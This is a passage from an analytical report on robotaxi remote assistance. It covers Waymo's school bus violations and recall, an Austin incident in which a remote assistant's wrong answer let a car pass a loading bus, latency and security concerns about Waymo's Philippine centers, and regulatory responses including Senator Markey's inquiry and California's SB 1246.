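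The outside audit supports Peña's claim that assistants do not drive the cars, but it offers much less evidence of how well the program handles heavy demand. The best practice comes from the industry, and its abstract covers definitions, training, the events that lead a car to request help, and the data an assistant might need. The abstract mentions no minimum staffing level or maximum waiting time. A company could follow such guidance and still have too few assistants available when a third of a city loses power.

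After the outage, former NHTSA adviser Missy Cummings argued that regulators should control how robotaxi companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Waymo told the utilities commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's current rulemaking. The company had already identified fixes, but without outside rules the public has to trust that they are sufficient.

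California's motor vehicle department moved partway toward Cummings' position in April 2026. Its new rules set license and training requirements for remote drivers and assistants and require companies to report more about immobilized cars, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Automated cars must also leave an area when authorities close it to them during an emergency, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A car waiting in a queue for a remote assistant's answer might not be able to comply.

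SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026), industry guidance published in August, covers how companies should train, qualify and assess remote assistants. TÜV SÜD's audit predates it, so the auditors could not have tested Waymo's training against it.

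## Stopped school buses and a remote assistant's wrong answer

On January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus, as the law requires. The car sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant answered incorrectly, and the car drove past while children were boarding. A month earlier, Waymo had issued a recall meant to keep its cars from passing stopped school buses.

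A loading school bus flashes red lights and extends its stop arm, a stop sign that swings out from the driver's side. Every state requires traffic in both directions to stop for the bus on a two-lane road without a median, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). Texas also requires drivers to remain stopped. Stopping protects children who cross in front of the bus, where other drivers may not see them until they step out.

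### Atlanta and Austin in the fall of 2025

Federal attention began with a video from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how a Waymo approached the right side of a stopped bus from a side street on September 22. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and continued down the other side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on October 17. It had only this one incident on file, but thought earlier ones were likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

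Atlanta's schools had recorded Waymo cars illegally passing school buses at least six times by mid-December, according to Axios' *Waymo cars passed Atlanta school buses at least 6 times* (2025), and nine times by late January. Austin has better records of these violations because the school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, as School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* explains. The cameras automatically send possible violations to a contractor, BusPatrol, whose staff review the video before passing it on. The city mails the ticket to the vehicle's registered owner, in these cases Waymo. At $300 each, 24 tickets would cost the company $7,200.

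Austin's published totals differ mainly because they come from different dates. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter sent to Waymo on November 20, lists 19 violations. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates them between August 19, the first day of school, and November 14. The total reached 20 by December 1 and 24 by the middle of January. Blad's count appeared two weeks later but was only 23, probably because it leaves out a January 14 violation included in the 24.

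The violations averaged 1.5 a week, according to the letter. In one, a Waymo stopped while a student crossed in front of it, then drove past the bus with the student still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo suspend service from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused the suspension, which would have taken its cars off the road for more than eight hours of each school day, including both rush hours.

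### What the December recall fixed

Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed not to obstruct "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. For example, a car blocking a city bus that is trying to pull out should move. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new way of predicting what other road users will do. With this software, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on.

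Waymo's engineers found the problem in October, and on October 30 a safety committee decided to release a fix ahead of the normal schedule. The new software prioritizes staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of its way. Waymo installed it in stages between November 5 and November 17.

Those dates help explain an angry passage in the district's letter. Five of the 19 violations came after Waymo assured the district on November 5 that software updates were in place. Waymo had only begun installing the updates that day, and all five violations happened before it finished. The cars involved may still have been running the old software, so the violations do not prove that the updates failed, though Waymo's assurance was premature.

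Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, emailed Waymo on November 24 to ask whether it had suspended service during school hours, whether it had a suitable fix, and whether it planned a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka, 2025). Waymo announced a recall on December 5 and filed it five days later. It covered 3,067 vehicles but took none off the road, because all of them already had the new software. The company said its fixes were sufficient and again declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

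The recall may have addressed only part of the problem. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, the last on November 14, but Austin alone had counted 19 violations by then. The other violations may have had different causes, or Waymo may not yet have matched them to citations.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asked whether the school bus behavior was old and had gone unnoticed, or was new in the fall of 2025. Koopman argued that if it was new, the safe miles Waymo had already driven did not predict how its later software would behave around school buses. Waymo says in the filing that this fault first appeared with the August release, a month after the fleet had passed 100 million driverless miles.

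### The violations after the recall

In December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transportation director, told School Transportation News. Parking lot tests are useful for checking whether a car recognizes different kinds of buses, but they lack the traffic that complicated the scene on January 12.

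On December 19, nine days after the recall filing, a bus camera recorded a Waymo moving through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to the bus. The January 12 violation followed, then one on January 14 involving a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB opened its investigation on January 23, the same day as the Santa Monica crash.

### The wrong answer on East Oltorf Street

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), preliminary findings from March 3, reconstructs the January 12 incident from video. At about 7:55 a.m., in daylight and clear weather, a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The street has a 35 mph speed limit and two through lanes in each direction, separated by a turning lane rather than a median.

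An empty Waymo coming the other way in the left eastbound through lane was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.

The Waymo sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another vehicle passed in the right eastbound lane. The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended, and the vehicle behind the Waymo followed. In total, six vehicles passed the bus, including the Waymo, and nobody was hurt.

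*NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the Waymo asked for remote assistance because other vehicles were passing the bus. The NTSB gives only the order of events, but the explanation is plausible. Drivers usually stop for a loading bus, so three vehicles passing this bus would wrongly suggest that it was not loading.

The NTSB has not explained why the assistant said no. The question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so "No" could have been an answer to either part. Flashing lights are also dark part of the time, so someone who glanced at them and overlooked the stop arms could have thought the signals were off.

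*Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigative report on remote staff by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, raises two other possible explanations, that the assistant lacked a US driver's license or that a slow connection supplied outdated information. The first could apply to Waymo's staff abroad, who hold local licenses, but the NTSB placed this assistant in Michigan. The assistant therefore very probably had a US license, and the case is not evidence against foreign staff.

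A slow connection is also unlikely to have caused the wrong answer. The Waymo had already stopped for the bus when it contacted the remote assistant, and the stop arms were still out when it drove past. Even a picture a full second old, far beyond Waymo's typical US delay, would presumably have shown the arms extended. The NTSB has not published the delay in this case, and a poor connection could still have blurred or interrupted the picture.

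### Why refusing bad advice did not help

Waymo told Markey that its automated driving system "can also reject" an assistant's suggestions. Every company Markey's staff surveyed gave a similar assurance, and the staff argue that the Austin incident casts doubt on it. The incident is consistent with Waymo's statement, since a car that can reject advice may still accept some bad advice. But it shows that the ability to reject advice is a weak protection in some of the cases where cars need help most.

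A car can reject advice to take a path that would hit a cyclist because its own sensors contradict that advice. On East Oltorf Street, the car had asked for help because its software had not determined whether the school bus signals were active, so it had no firm conclusion to contradict the assistant's wrong answer of "No". A check for obstacles would not have caught the error either, because the lane ahead was apparently clear. The danger was that a child might step out, which is what the stop arms were there to warn of.

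The effect of an assistant's wrong answer depends on how confident the car's software already was. Suppose assistants answer this question correctly 99 percent of the time. If the software starts with a 50 percent probability that the signals are on, a "No" should lower it to 1 percent, and the car will probably go. If the software starts at 99.9 percent, the same answer lowers it only to about 91 percent, and the car should stay where it is. Waymo's software may combine the evidence differently, but any system that gives real weight to human answers will be easier to mislead when it is unsure.

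As it drove past, the car kept receiving images of the bus and its extended arms, and it could have stopped again if its software had recognized the arms. This makes its failure to stop again harder to excuse than its initial reliance on the remote assistant's answer.

Waymo could make such mistakes rarer by requiring a second assistant to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. If each assistant were wrong 1 percent of the time and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong only once in 10,000 cases. The true rate would be higher, because a poor camera view could mislead both. Waymo could also have its cars wait until the bus moves, unless something else is clearly wrong. Waiting unnecessarily delays the car by perhaps half a minute, while leaving too early could kill a child, so even a 1 percent chance that the signals are on is a good reason to wait.

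NHTSA had asked Waymo about remote assistance around stopped school buses nearly six weeks before the incident. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated December 3, the agency asked what role remote assistance plays and what criteria the car or the assistant uses to decide that the car may proceed. It also requested video of any remote assistance in the incidents under investigation.

### Thousands of school bus encounters a week

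In a January 23 statement quoted by Blad, Peña wrote that Waymo's cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", that none of the events had involved a collision, and that the company was confident its performance was "superior to human drivers".

The violation rate depends on how many thousands of encounters Peña meant and how many violations went unseen. Austin's cameras caught 1.5 violations a week in the fall of 2025, but most other places had no comparable record, so dividing Austin's violations by nationwide encounters would be misleading. The last column of the table assumes that a tenth of the encounters were in Austin. The city accounted for about 5 percent of Waymo's driverless miles through September 2025, but its share was probably higher by that fall because the service there was newer.

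| Encounters per week nationwide | Violation rate if Austin's were the only ones | Violation rate in Austin, with a tenth of encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 130 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 330 |
| 9,000 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 600 |

Even these rates may be too favorable, since an "encounter" might include a moving bus or one with its lights off. NHTSA asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is a more useful number.

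Human drivers also often pass stopped school buses illegally. The state directors of pupil transportation estimate from a survey that drivers commit 42 million violations a year nationwide. In Austin, cameras record a little over 7,000 a year, down from between 10,000 and 12,000 before the district worked with BusPatrol. That is about 195 a week over a 36-week school year, so Waymo committed less than 1 percent of the city's violations.

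But Waymo did far less than 1 percent of the city's driving. If a tenth of its two million weekly miles were in Austin, it would have driven 200,000 miles there each week and committed 7.5 violations per million miles. Americans drive roughly 9,500 miles per person a year, or about 180 million miles a week for a city of a million people. By that estimate, human drivers in Austin commit about 1.1 violations per million miles. If half of those miles are on highways, where school buses seldom stop, the rate on other streets is about 2.1.

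Waymo's cars thus passed school buses illegally three to seven times as often as human drivers did. The estimate is rough, but the cars would need to have driven several times the assumed mileage in Austin to match human drivers. Koopman's own estimate was "perhaps 10x worse". In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman complained that an earlier Waymo statement claimed only to have "invested" in outperforming humans around school buses. Peña's January statement went further, and Austin's figures for the previous fall contradict it.

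### Why a violation matters without a crash

The absence of collisions is somewhat reassuring. Waymo noted in its recall filing that its cars' pedestrian sensors keep working while a car passes a bus. A human who drives past because she is looking at her phone has no such backup. But 24 violations are too few to estimate the danger well. Even if each carried a 12 percent chance of hitting someone, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no collisions. The true risk is surely much lower, since human drivers commit millions of these violations each year and injure far fewer children than a 12 percent rate would imply.

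The Santa Monica crash better shows what could go wrong. The Waymo braked but still hit a girl who came out from behind an SUV. A child crossing in front of a school bus is also hidden until the last moment, and the stop arm is meant to keep the child's safety from depending on how quickly an approaching vehicle can brake.

Koopman argues that regulators should act on repeated violations before a child dies. A human driver who passed stopped school buses dozens of times would probably lose her license, so Koopman suggests a points system for automated cars like the one for human drivers. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, whose fleet in Austin drives as much in a week as many hundreds of people do. But those cars share software, so their violations can have a common cause.

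A reader of Koopman's article objected that most people commit many traffic violations a day, and suggested that it may be acceptable for automated cars to do worse in a few rare situations if they prevent many deaths overall. Waymo's record on injury crashes lends some support to this argument, especially against a suspension that would replace its rides with human driving for eight hours a day. But Waymo had less disruptive options. Koopman mentions putting safety drivers in the cars at school hours or using the districts' bus-tracking apps to keep the cars away from buses. Either could have reduced the violations while keeping most of the benefit.

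### The investigations and Waymo's later fixes

Another Waymo passed a stopped Austin school bus on March 25, 2026, while children were boarding. The NTSB added the case to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026). The station reported that the NTSB was also reviewing cases of Waymo cars driving past lowered railroad crossing arms.

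On November 6, NHTSA closed its original evaluation and replaced it with a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall solved the problem. The query covers 2,895 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system. NHTSA wants to know whether the software fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It says most of the incidents it identified took place after November 17, 2025, by which time Waymo had finished installing the fix. The query could lead to another recall, though it is not a finding that the fix failed.

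NHTSA keeps the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out. If the agency counted all 19 of Austin's early violations, it must know of at least 20 after the fix, many more than Austin had reported by mid-January. But the agency may have left out some of the 19, since its summary lists only eight citations from Austin. NHTSA also asked Waymo about a wider range of behavior, including passing a bus that was only starting to extend its stop arm.

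Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. By early November, Austin schools had been in session for about 20 weeks of that period. At the previous fall's rate, the city's cameras would have caught about 30 violations in that time, and human drivers covering 200,000 miles a week would have committed between 4 and 9. If Waymo's statement is complete, its cars have improved greatly and may now do better than human drivers around school buses. But a lack of citations is weaker evidence in cities without cameras. Waymo also did not mention in its reply any change to how remote assistants answer questions about school buses.

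The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the January 12 incident. Koopman expected its final report between January 2027 and January 2028, 12 to 24 months after the investigation began. The board's recommendations, which are not binding, could cover remote assistance as well as software. Koopman noted that the board had rated as unacceptable several of NHTSA's responses to the board's earlier recommendations on automated vehicles.

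In late November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars, partly because they failed to stay stopped when police officers signaled by hand, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). As with the school buses, the cars stopped but did not wait long enough. The recall covers about 1,600 more cars than NHTSA's school bus query, which is limited to the fifth-generation system.

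## Waymo's remote assistants in the Philippines

The assistant who gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus worked in Michigan, but most of the public argument over Waymo's remote staff concerns those in the Philippines. Peña mentioned them at the February hearing when Markey pressed him on where the remote staff worked.

### What Markey asked and what Peña knew

Markey had already asked about the remote assistants a day earlier, in a February 3 letter to Waymo's co-chief executives (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). He asked how many the company had, where they worked, and how it supervised any who were abroad, and he gave Waymo two weeks to reply.

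At the hearing, Peña said that the car always does its own driving and that the assistants' guidance is "just one additional input." Markey asked whether a human helps the car through difficult situations, and Peña said yes. Peña said some of the assistants worked in the United States and some abroad, and he named the Philippines when Markey asked which countries. When Markey asked what share were overseas, Peña replied, "I just don't have that number," according to The Blaze.

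Sources differ on what Markey called "completely unacceptable". The Daily Caller News Foundation places the remark directly after Peña's failure to give the percentage, while Gadget Review's *Waymo’s “Driverless” Cars Actually Phone Friends in the Philippines* treats it as a criticism of the overseas staffing itself. Markey objected to both. A safety chief might reasonably not know a staffing figure offhand, but Waymo had received the question the day before, and the answer turned out to be "about half".

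As the exchange spread quickly online, its meaning changed. SFist's *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026) reproduces a post from the next day about "remote vehicle operators in the Philippines", which readers could easily take to mean that the workers drive the cars. NDTV reported that the cars can "switch to remote drivers" in unusual situations, although the same article explained that these workers do not steer or brake. Other posts claimed that teleoperators in the Philippines were secretly controlling the cars. A reporter who had watched the full two-hour hearing corrected that claim in TechYes' *No, remote operators in the Philippines are not ‘controlling’ Waymo robotaxis* (2026).

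Despite the correction, Representative Buddy Carter, a Georgia Republican, wrote to the Transportation Department twelve days after the hearing to ask for an investigation. In his letter, he warned that people abroad might influence or "directly" control what vehicles do on American streets (Office of Representative Buddy Carter, 2026).

Markey was more careful in his February 3 letter. He wrote that remote assistance operators do not directly control steering, braking or acceleration, but added that driving a car and giving it specific directions can be hard to tell apart in practice. His use of "operator" probably contributed to the confusion. Waymo prefers "agent", but it also used "operators" several times in its reply to him.

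Waymo had already disclosed before the hearing that people help its cars. It described the practice in a May 2024 blog post, with videos of assistants at work, and announced the audit of its program in November 2025. Gadget Review notes that the offshore part received less attention. Markey's questions brought out where the assistants work.

### How Waymo runs the Philippine centers

Waymo told Markey in its February 17 reply that it has remote assistance sites in Arizona, Michigan and two Philippine cities, which it did not name. It said about half of its assistants work in the Philippines. If the split is the same at every hour, about 35 of the 70 people on duty are there.

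The split may well vary, because the time difference makes Philippine staff especially useful during the American night. One of the shifts Waymo lists runs from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. In winter, those hours in California are 1 p.m. to 10 p.m. in the Philippines, so an assistant there can cover them without working overnight.

Outside vendors oversee the Philippine assistants, under Waymo's direct supervision. The vendors' supervisors help with live questions and work with Waymo's program managers to check the quality of answers. CleanTechnica's *Waymo’s Remote Operations Strategy Highlights Why the Philippines is a Critical Hub* (2026) says Waymo chose the Philippines for its strong English and for workers with backgrounds in mapping, vehicle systems and driver assistance. The article is promotional in tone, but the Philippines does have a large call center industry experienced in serving American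 customers at all hours.

Each overseas assistant must have a driver's license recognized by the Philippine Land Transportation Office and score at least B2 on the European scale for language ability. Waymo continuously verifies the license. B2 is the fourth of six levels, at which a person can generally talk with native speakers without strain on either side. Applicants in all locations are tested for color blindness and spatial recognition, which are relevant to judging signals and suggesting paths. The overseas staff are also trained in local American road rules.

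Waymo tests all assistants for drugs when it hires them. Every three months, it also randomly tests 45 percent of them for drugs and alcohol. If it selects them independently each time, about 9 percent of assistants would go a year without a random test (0.55⁴ ≈ 0.09).

Waymo's US-based Event Response Team, rather than its Philippine staff, handles the most complex tasks. A police officer at a crash should therefore be talking to someone in the United States, while staff in either country may answer a question about which lane a row of cones has closed.

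### Delay

Markey's first objection was that an assistant thousands of miles away might see an outdated picture and give unsafe advice. Waymo replied that the median one-way latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and assistant, is 150 milliseconds for its American centers and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. It compared these figures with the blink of an eye, which takes 100 to 400 milliseconds.

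A car travels 37 feet per second at 25 mph and 95 feet per second at 65 mph. The table shows how far the car travels during each delay and during five seconds, a plausible time for a person to look at the scene and answer.

| Car's speed | US center, 150 ms | Philippine center, 250 ms | Human answer, 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 5.5 feet | 9.2 feet | 183 feet |
| 65 mph | 14 feet | 24 feet | 477 feet |

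The picture has to reach the assistant and the answer has to return, so the total transmission delay is about twice the one-way delay, or 0.3 seconds for an American center and 0.5 for a Philippine one. If the assistant takes five seconds to answer, the whole exchange takes 5.3 or 5.5 seconds. Moving the work to Arizona would make it about 4 percent faster, much less than the likely difference between a quick assistant and a slow one. Many cars are also stopped when they request help, so they travel no distance while they wait.

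An extra 0.2 seconds could sometimes matter. Suppose a worker at a construction site turns a sign from "slow" to "stop" once a minute, and a remote assistant tells the car it may go. When she answers, the video she sees is a quarter of a second old, and her answer takes another quarter of a second to reach the car. The chance that the sign changes during that half second is about 1 in 120, compared with 1 in 200 if she worked at an American center. In either case the car must detect the change itself, because no assistant can answer instantly.

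In his letter, Markey cited research on remote driving, not remote assistance, in which a latency of 300 milliseconds worsened driving performance. His office acknowledges in a later report that no research or federal standard has established a dangerous latency for remote assistance. The research Markey cited is a good reason not to let anyone drive a Waymo from the Philippines, and Waymo says it doesn't use remote driving because remote driving is sensitive to latency.

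Waymo and Markey also disagree about whether distance causes the delay. Waymo says the route through the network affects latency far more than distance does, and points out that its two American centers are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same latency. Markey's staff reply that latency is two-thirds higher overseas. Light in optical fiber travels about 124 miles in a millisecond, so it takes at least 56 milliseconds to cover the roughly 7,000 miles from San Francisco to Manila. Distance therefore accounts for more than half of the extra 100 milliseconds overseas, but very little of the 150-millisecond latency at Waymo's American centers.

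A better criticism is that Waymo gave only medians. Half of all signals take longer than the median, and Markey had also asked for the worst case. A connection that freezes for ten seconds would cause far more trouble than one that is always a tenth of a second slower. Waymo says its staff must escalate significant delays and that a car without a stable connection will look for a safe place to pull over. Markey's staff object that this assumes the car can find such a place without help. Their objection applies to American centers too, but a longer route may fail more often. Waymo could address this concern by publishing how often each center loses its connection.

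### What a US driver's license would add

Markey's staff found that only Waymo had a substantial share of remote assistants without US driver's licenses. They argued that a foreign license is no substitute because traffic rules differ by country. Carter also suggested that the assistants might not understand English or American road signs.

The language requirement answers much of Carter's concern, at least on paper. B2 English is more than enough for the questions the assistants have to read, such as whether a school bus has its signals on. The difference in road rules is more serious. Filipinos drive on the right, as Americans do, but some American rules are unusual elsewhere, such as having to stop for a school bus on the other side of the road. Someone who learned to drive in Michigan has probably known that rule since childhood, but an assistant who learned in the Philippines may know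 it only from Waymo's training.

A US license would show that a remote assistant had once passed a state's tests of road rules, vision and driving. American authorities could also check the assistant's record and suspend the license. But a license would not show that the assistant could interpret a confusing construction scene through a car's cameras, or knew the rules in the state where the car was. For example, Waymo's assistants in Michigan help cars in Texas, but Michigan does not test drivers on Texas law.

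Markey likened remote assistants to federally regulated aircraft dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground with the captain, and his comparison suggests a better requirement. McNamara, who wrote Waymo's reply and flew fighter jets for the Navy, answered that dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish, while Waymo's assistants answer one question and move on to another car. The difference is real, but it does not explain why the public should have no say in the assistants' qualifications. Regulators could require assistants, wherever they live, to pass an exam on American traffic law and on the tasks themselves. An outside examiner could build on Waymo's existing certification tests.

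Koopman thinks the issue is whether the remote assistants are drivers. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that providing "one additional input" can be enough to make someone a driver, and complains that Peña did not plainly deny that the assistants are drivers when he had the chance. If the law treated them as drivers, a license would become mandatory. Waymo wrote to Markey that it does not "utilize remote drivers", which comes close to the denial Koopman wanted, though a letter to a senator may not bind the company in court.

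Koopman also suggests that a Waymo that requests help arguably drops to Level 2 for some tens of seconds and then returns to Level 4. This description fits the usual case poorly, because the assistants do not supervise the car as Level 2 requires. It fits better when the car relies on the assistant to see something, as it did with the school bus's signals, because an assistant who makes the only firm judgment about a signal is doing a small part of the dynamic driving task.

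### Foreign jurisdiction and the takeover of a center

Markey told Peña that overseas staff could introduce "tremendous cybersecurity vulnerabilities". SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* quotes Peña's general answer that Waymo looks for vulnerabilities and assesses risks. Markey had also warned in his letter that hostile actors could physically seize an overseas center and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles".

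In a later, more specific reply, Waymo said it encrypts the link between cars and assistants, requires staff to log in with a physical security device on a company-managed computer, bans personal phones from the operations floor, and restricts entry by badge. But its main defense is that the car drives itself and can refuse unsafe guidance, so someone who took over a center could not steer the cars directly.

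If that description is accurate, intruders could not steer a Waymo into a crowd, but they could still cause trouble. If they seized one Philippine center with 18 assistants logged in and answered a request every 30 seconds at each desk, they could give about 2,200 false answers an hour, provided the cars sent that many requests. The cars should reject some of these answers but might accept others, as happened in Austin. Intruders could also leave requests unanswered, and some cars would then sit in traffic as they did during the San Francisco blackout.

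The damage from a captured center would depend largely on how soon Waymo noticed. Waymo can reassign work automatically when a center fails, so it could presumably cut off a captured one and send the questions to other centers. Because it has centers in two countries, a storm, riot or power failure in the Philippines would leave Arizona and Michigan working. A ban on foreign centers would remove some of that protection unless Waymo opened replacements.

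A dishonest employee could give the same false answers in Arizona as in the Philippines, so the difference between the two places is mostly legal. Carter complained that people abroad are beyond US jurisdiction and will not "face the consequences of their actions". That is too strong, since the Philippines is an American ally with an extradition treaty. But extradition is slow, and American police cannot enter a workplace there on a warrant alone. Waymo itself remains answerable in American courts for how it uses its vendors.

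Markey's staff also warn that foreign data protection rules may apply instead of American ones. This matters to passengers because an assistant who checks whether a car is empty or clean has to see the interior. Carter asked whether foreign staff can hear or see what passengers do, and whether anyone keeps the recordings. Waymo told Markey how it restricts access to its tools, but not how long it keeps interior images or whether Philippine staff handle the interior checks. It could answer both questions without revealing anything useful to a competitor.

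Waymo supports the connected vehicle rule, which it cited in its reply as a safeguard against foreign technology. The rule covers Chinese and Russian software and hardware, so it does not determine where a company's staff may work.

### Jobs and pay

Carter wanted the department to put Americans' safety and privacy above "cost-cutting or convenience". Lower wages are an obvious reason to send such work to the Philippines, but Waymo has not said that it chose the country to save money, and neither it nor its vendors have given Markey any pay figures.

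The number of jobs in the Philippines is small, about 150 if Waymo employs around 300 assistants in total. If each assistant there costs $20 an hour less than an American would, filling 35 posts around the clock would save about $6 million a year, or roughly 30 cents a ride at the 400,000 rides a week Waymo reported in February. The true saving could be half or double that, but Waymo had just announced $16 billion in new funding and could afford to move the work to the United States.

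In its reply, Waymo compared these overseas jobs with the hundreds it says it brings to each city, for mechanics, electricians, cleaners, security staff and others, but not with the driving jobs its cars might replace. A taxi driver who gives two rides an hour for 40 hours a week gives 80 rides, so 400,000 rides a week would take 5,000 full-time drivers. Drivers worried about their living therefore have much more reason to be concerned about the cars than about the 150 people overseas.

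The Service Employees International Union (SEIU) sponsored California's bill on robotaxi staff, SB 1246. The union's statement in the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis for legislators, is mostly about blocked fire engines and jammed emergency lines rather than overseas wages. SEIU 1021's *SB 1246 advances, brings California one step closer* includes a picture of gig workers rallying in March to hold the companies accountable. The union has an interest in drivers' jobs as well as safety, just as Waymo has an interest in cheap labor, but the blackout gave the union a strong safety case.

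### Laws and proposals on where assistants may work

When Markey wrote to the companies in February, he said that only Florida required remote operators to be in the United States. Waymo was already carrying passengers in Miami. Its reply to Markey does not make clear whether the Florida rule covers people who only give advice. If it does, Waymo must send questions from its Florida cars to staff in the United States.

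At the end of March, Markey published his report on the seven companies and asked NHTSA to investigate (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). His office also promised a bill with reporting requirements and standards for the assistants' location, latency and qualifications. Since all the companies had refused to say how often their cars request help, the reporting requirements might improve safety more than the rule on location.

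Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026) describes a federal proposal from May that would require "all remote assistants, driverless operations dispatchers, and remote drivers" to be in the United States or one of its territories. The proposal is a section of the BUILD America 250 Act, a surface transportation bill. It is part of a framework for commercial vehicles such as driverless trucks, so it would probably not cover Waymo's taxis.

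Because the rule allows assistants to work from U.S. territories, a company could comply by putting them in Guam, nearly 6,000 miles from San Francisco. This would bring the staff under American law but do little to reduce delay, which suggests that jurisdiction is the better argument for the rule.

California came closest to ending Waymo's use of remote assistants in the Philippines. The version of SB 1246 that went before the Assembly Committee on Transportation in June required remote assistants, as well as remote drivers, to be in the United States and hold a California license. It also required at least one remote worker for every five robotaxis. With all 3,000 of its cars in service, Waymo would have needed 600 people on duty instead of 70.

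The committee's analysts objected that only residents can get a California license, so the requirement would exclude Americans in other states. It would have excluded Waymo's assistants in Michigan and Arizona. The analysts also wrote that remote assistants should not need any US license because they do not drive. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* similarly criticized the bill for treating remote drivers and assistants alike, though their jobs differ greatly. SEIU kept pressing for the license, arguing that the cars replace humans.

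Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), requires only remote drivers to be in the United States and have a license valid for driving in California. It defines remote assistants separately, in much the same terms as J3016. Waymo's staff in the Philippines fit that definition, so they can keep working from there when the law takes effect in July 2028.

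The law's findings and summaries can be misleading. In the findings, the legislature still declares that people "providing remote input" must be in the country to avoid longer latency, but the binding section leaves them out. GovBuddy's summary, apparently from an older version, also applies the location and license rules to assistants, contradicting the text printed below it. SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) correctly limits those rules to remote drivers.

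The law may still affect the Philippine centers indirectly. From 2028, companies must have enough remote staff to respond immediately whenever a car or an official needs them, unless the wider telephone network has failed. Waymo could meet this requirement by hiring in either country.

Waymo does not appear to have announced any change to its overseas staffing as of early December 2026. In February it told Markey that it would keep "a mix of local and international" remote assistance as it expands worldwide, and the rules adopted since then have given it little reason to change that plan.

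## What Tesla and other companies disclosed about remote staff

On February 3, 2026, Markey sent questions about remote staff to Waymo and six other companies. Tesla, Zoox, May Mobility, Motional and Nuro work on passenger vehicles, and Aurora runs driverless trucks. The companies' answers showed that only Waymo used remote staff abroad and only Tesla let its remote staff drive cars in service.

### The inquiry and its five findings

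Each letter contained 14 questions. The first 11 covered the remote staff's duties, location, licenses and screening, as well as delay, security and record-keeping. The last three were requests for details of every crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part, a description of training practices, and copies of internal policies. Senator Markey's office (2026) set a deadline of February 17, which Aurora and Waymo met. Four companies replied on March 3, and Tesla replied on March 26, five days before Markey published his report.

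Senator Edward J. Markey's office drew five findings from the letters and later correspondence. No company would disclose how often its remote staff intervene. Only Waymo uses staff overseas, and only Waymo has a substantial share of staff without US driver's licenses. The delay between car and assistant varies widely, so each company seems to have chosen its own limit. Every company claimed that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the wrong answer in Austin called that into question.

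The companies' letters support most of this, but Tesla's letter contains no promise that its cars will ignore bad advice. Tesla wrote that remote actions take place within a "safety envelope", which limits speed and acceleration and requires a good connection and a car that is working properly. These limits make a bad command less harmful, but the car may still carry it out. Markey's staff may have received the promise in later correspondence.

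### How Tesla's remote staff can drive a car

Tesla told Markey that it has remote assistance centers in Austin, Texas, and Palo Alto, California. The workers there are all Tesla employees who have held a US license for at least three years. They wait for requests from a car or a passenger, and Tesla's software decides which car each of them connects to. They can talk to passengers, unlock doors, restart the car's systems, change its destination or path, and move it a short distance forward or backward.

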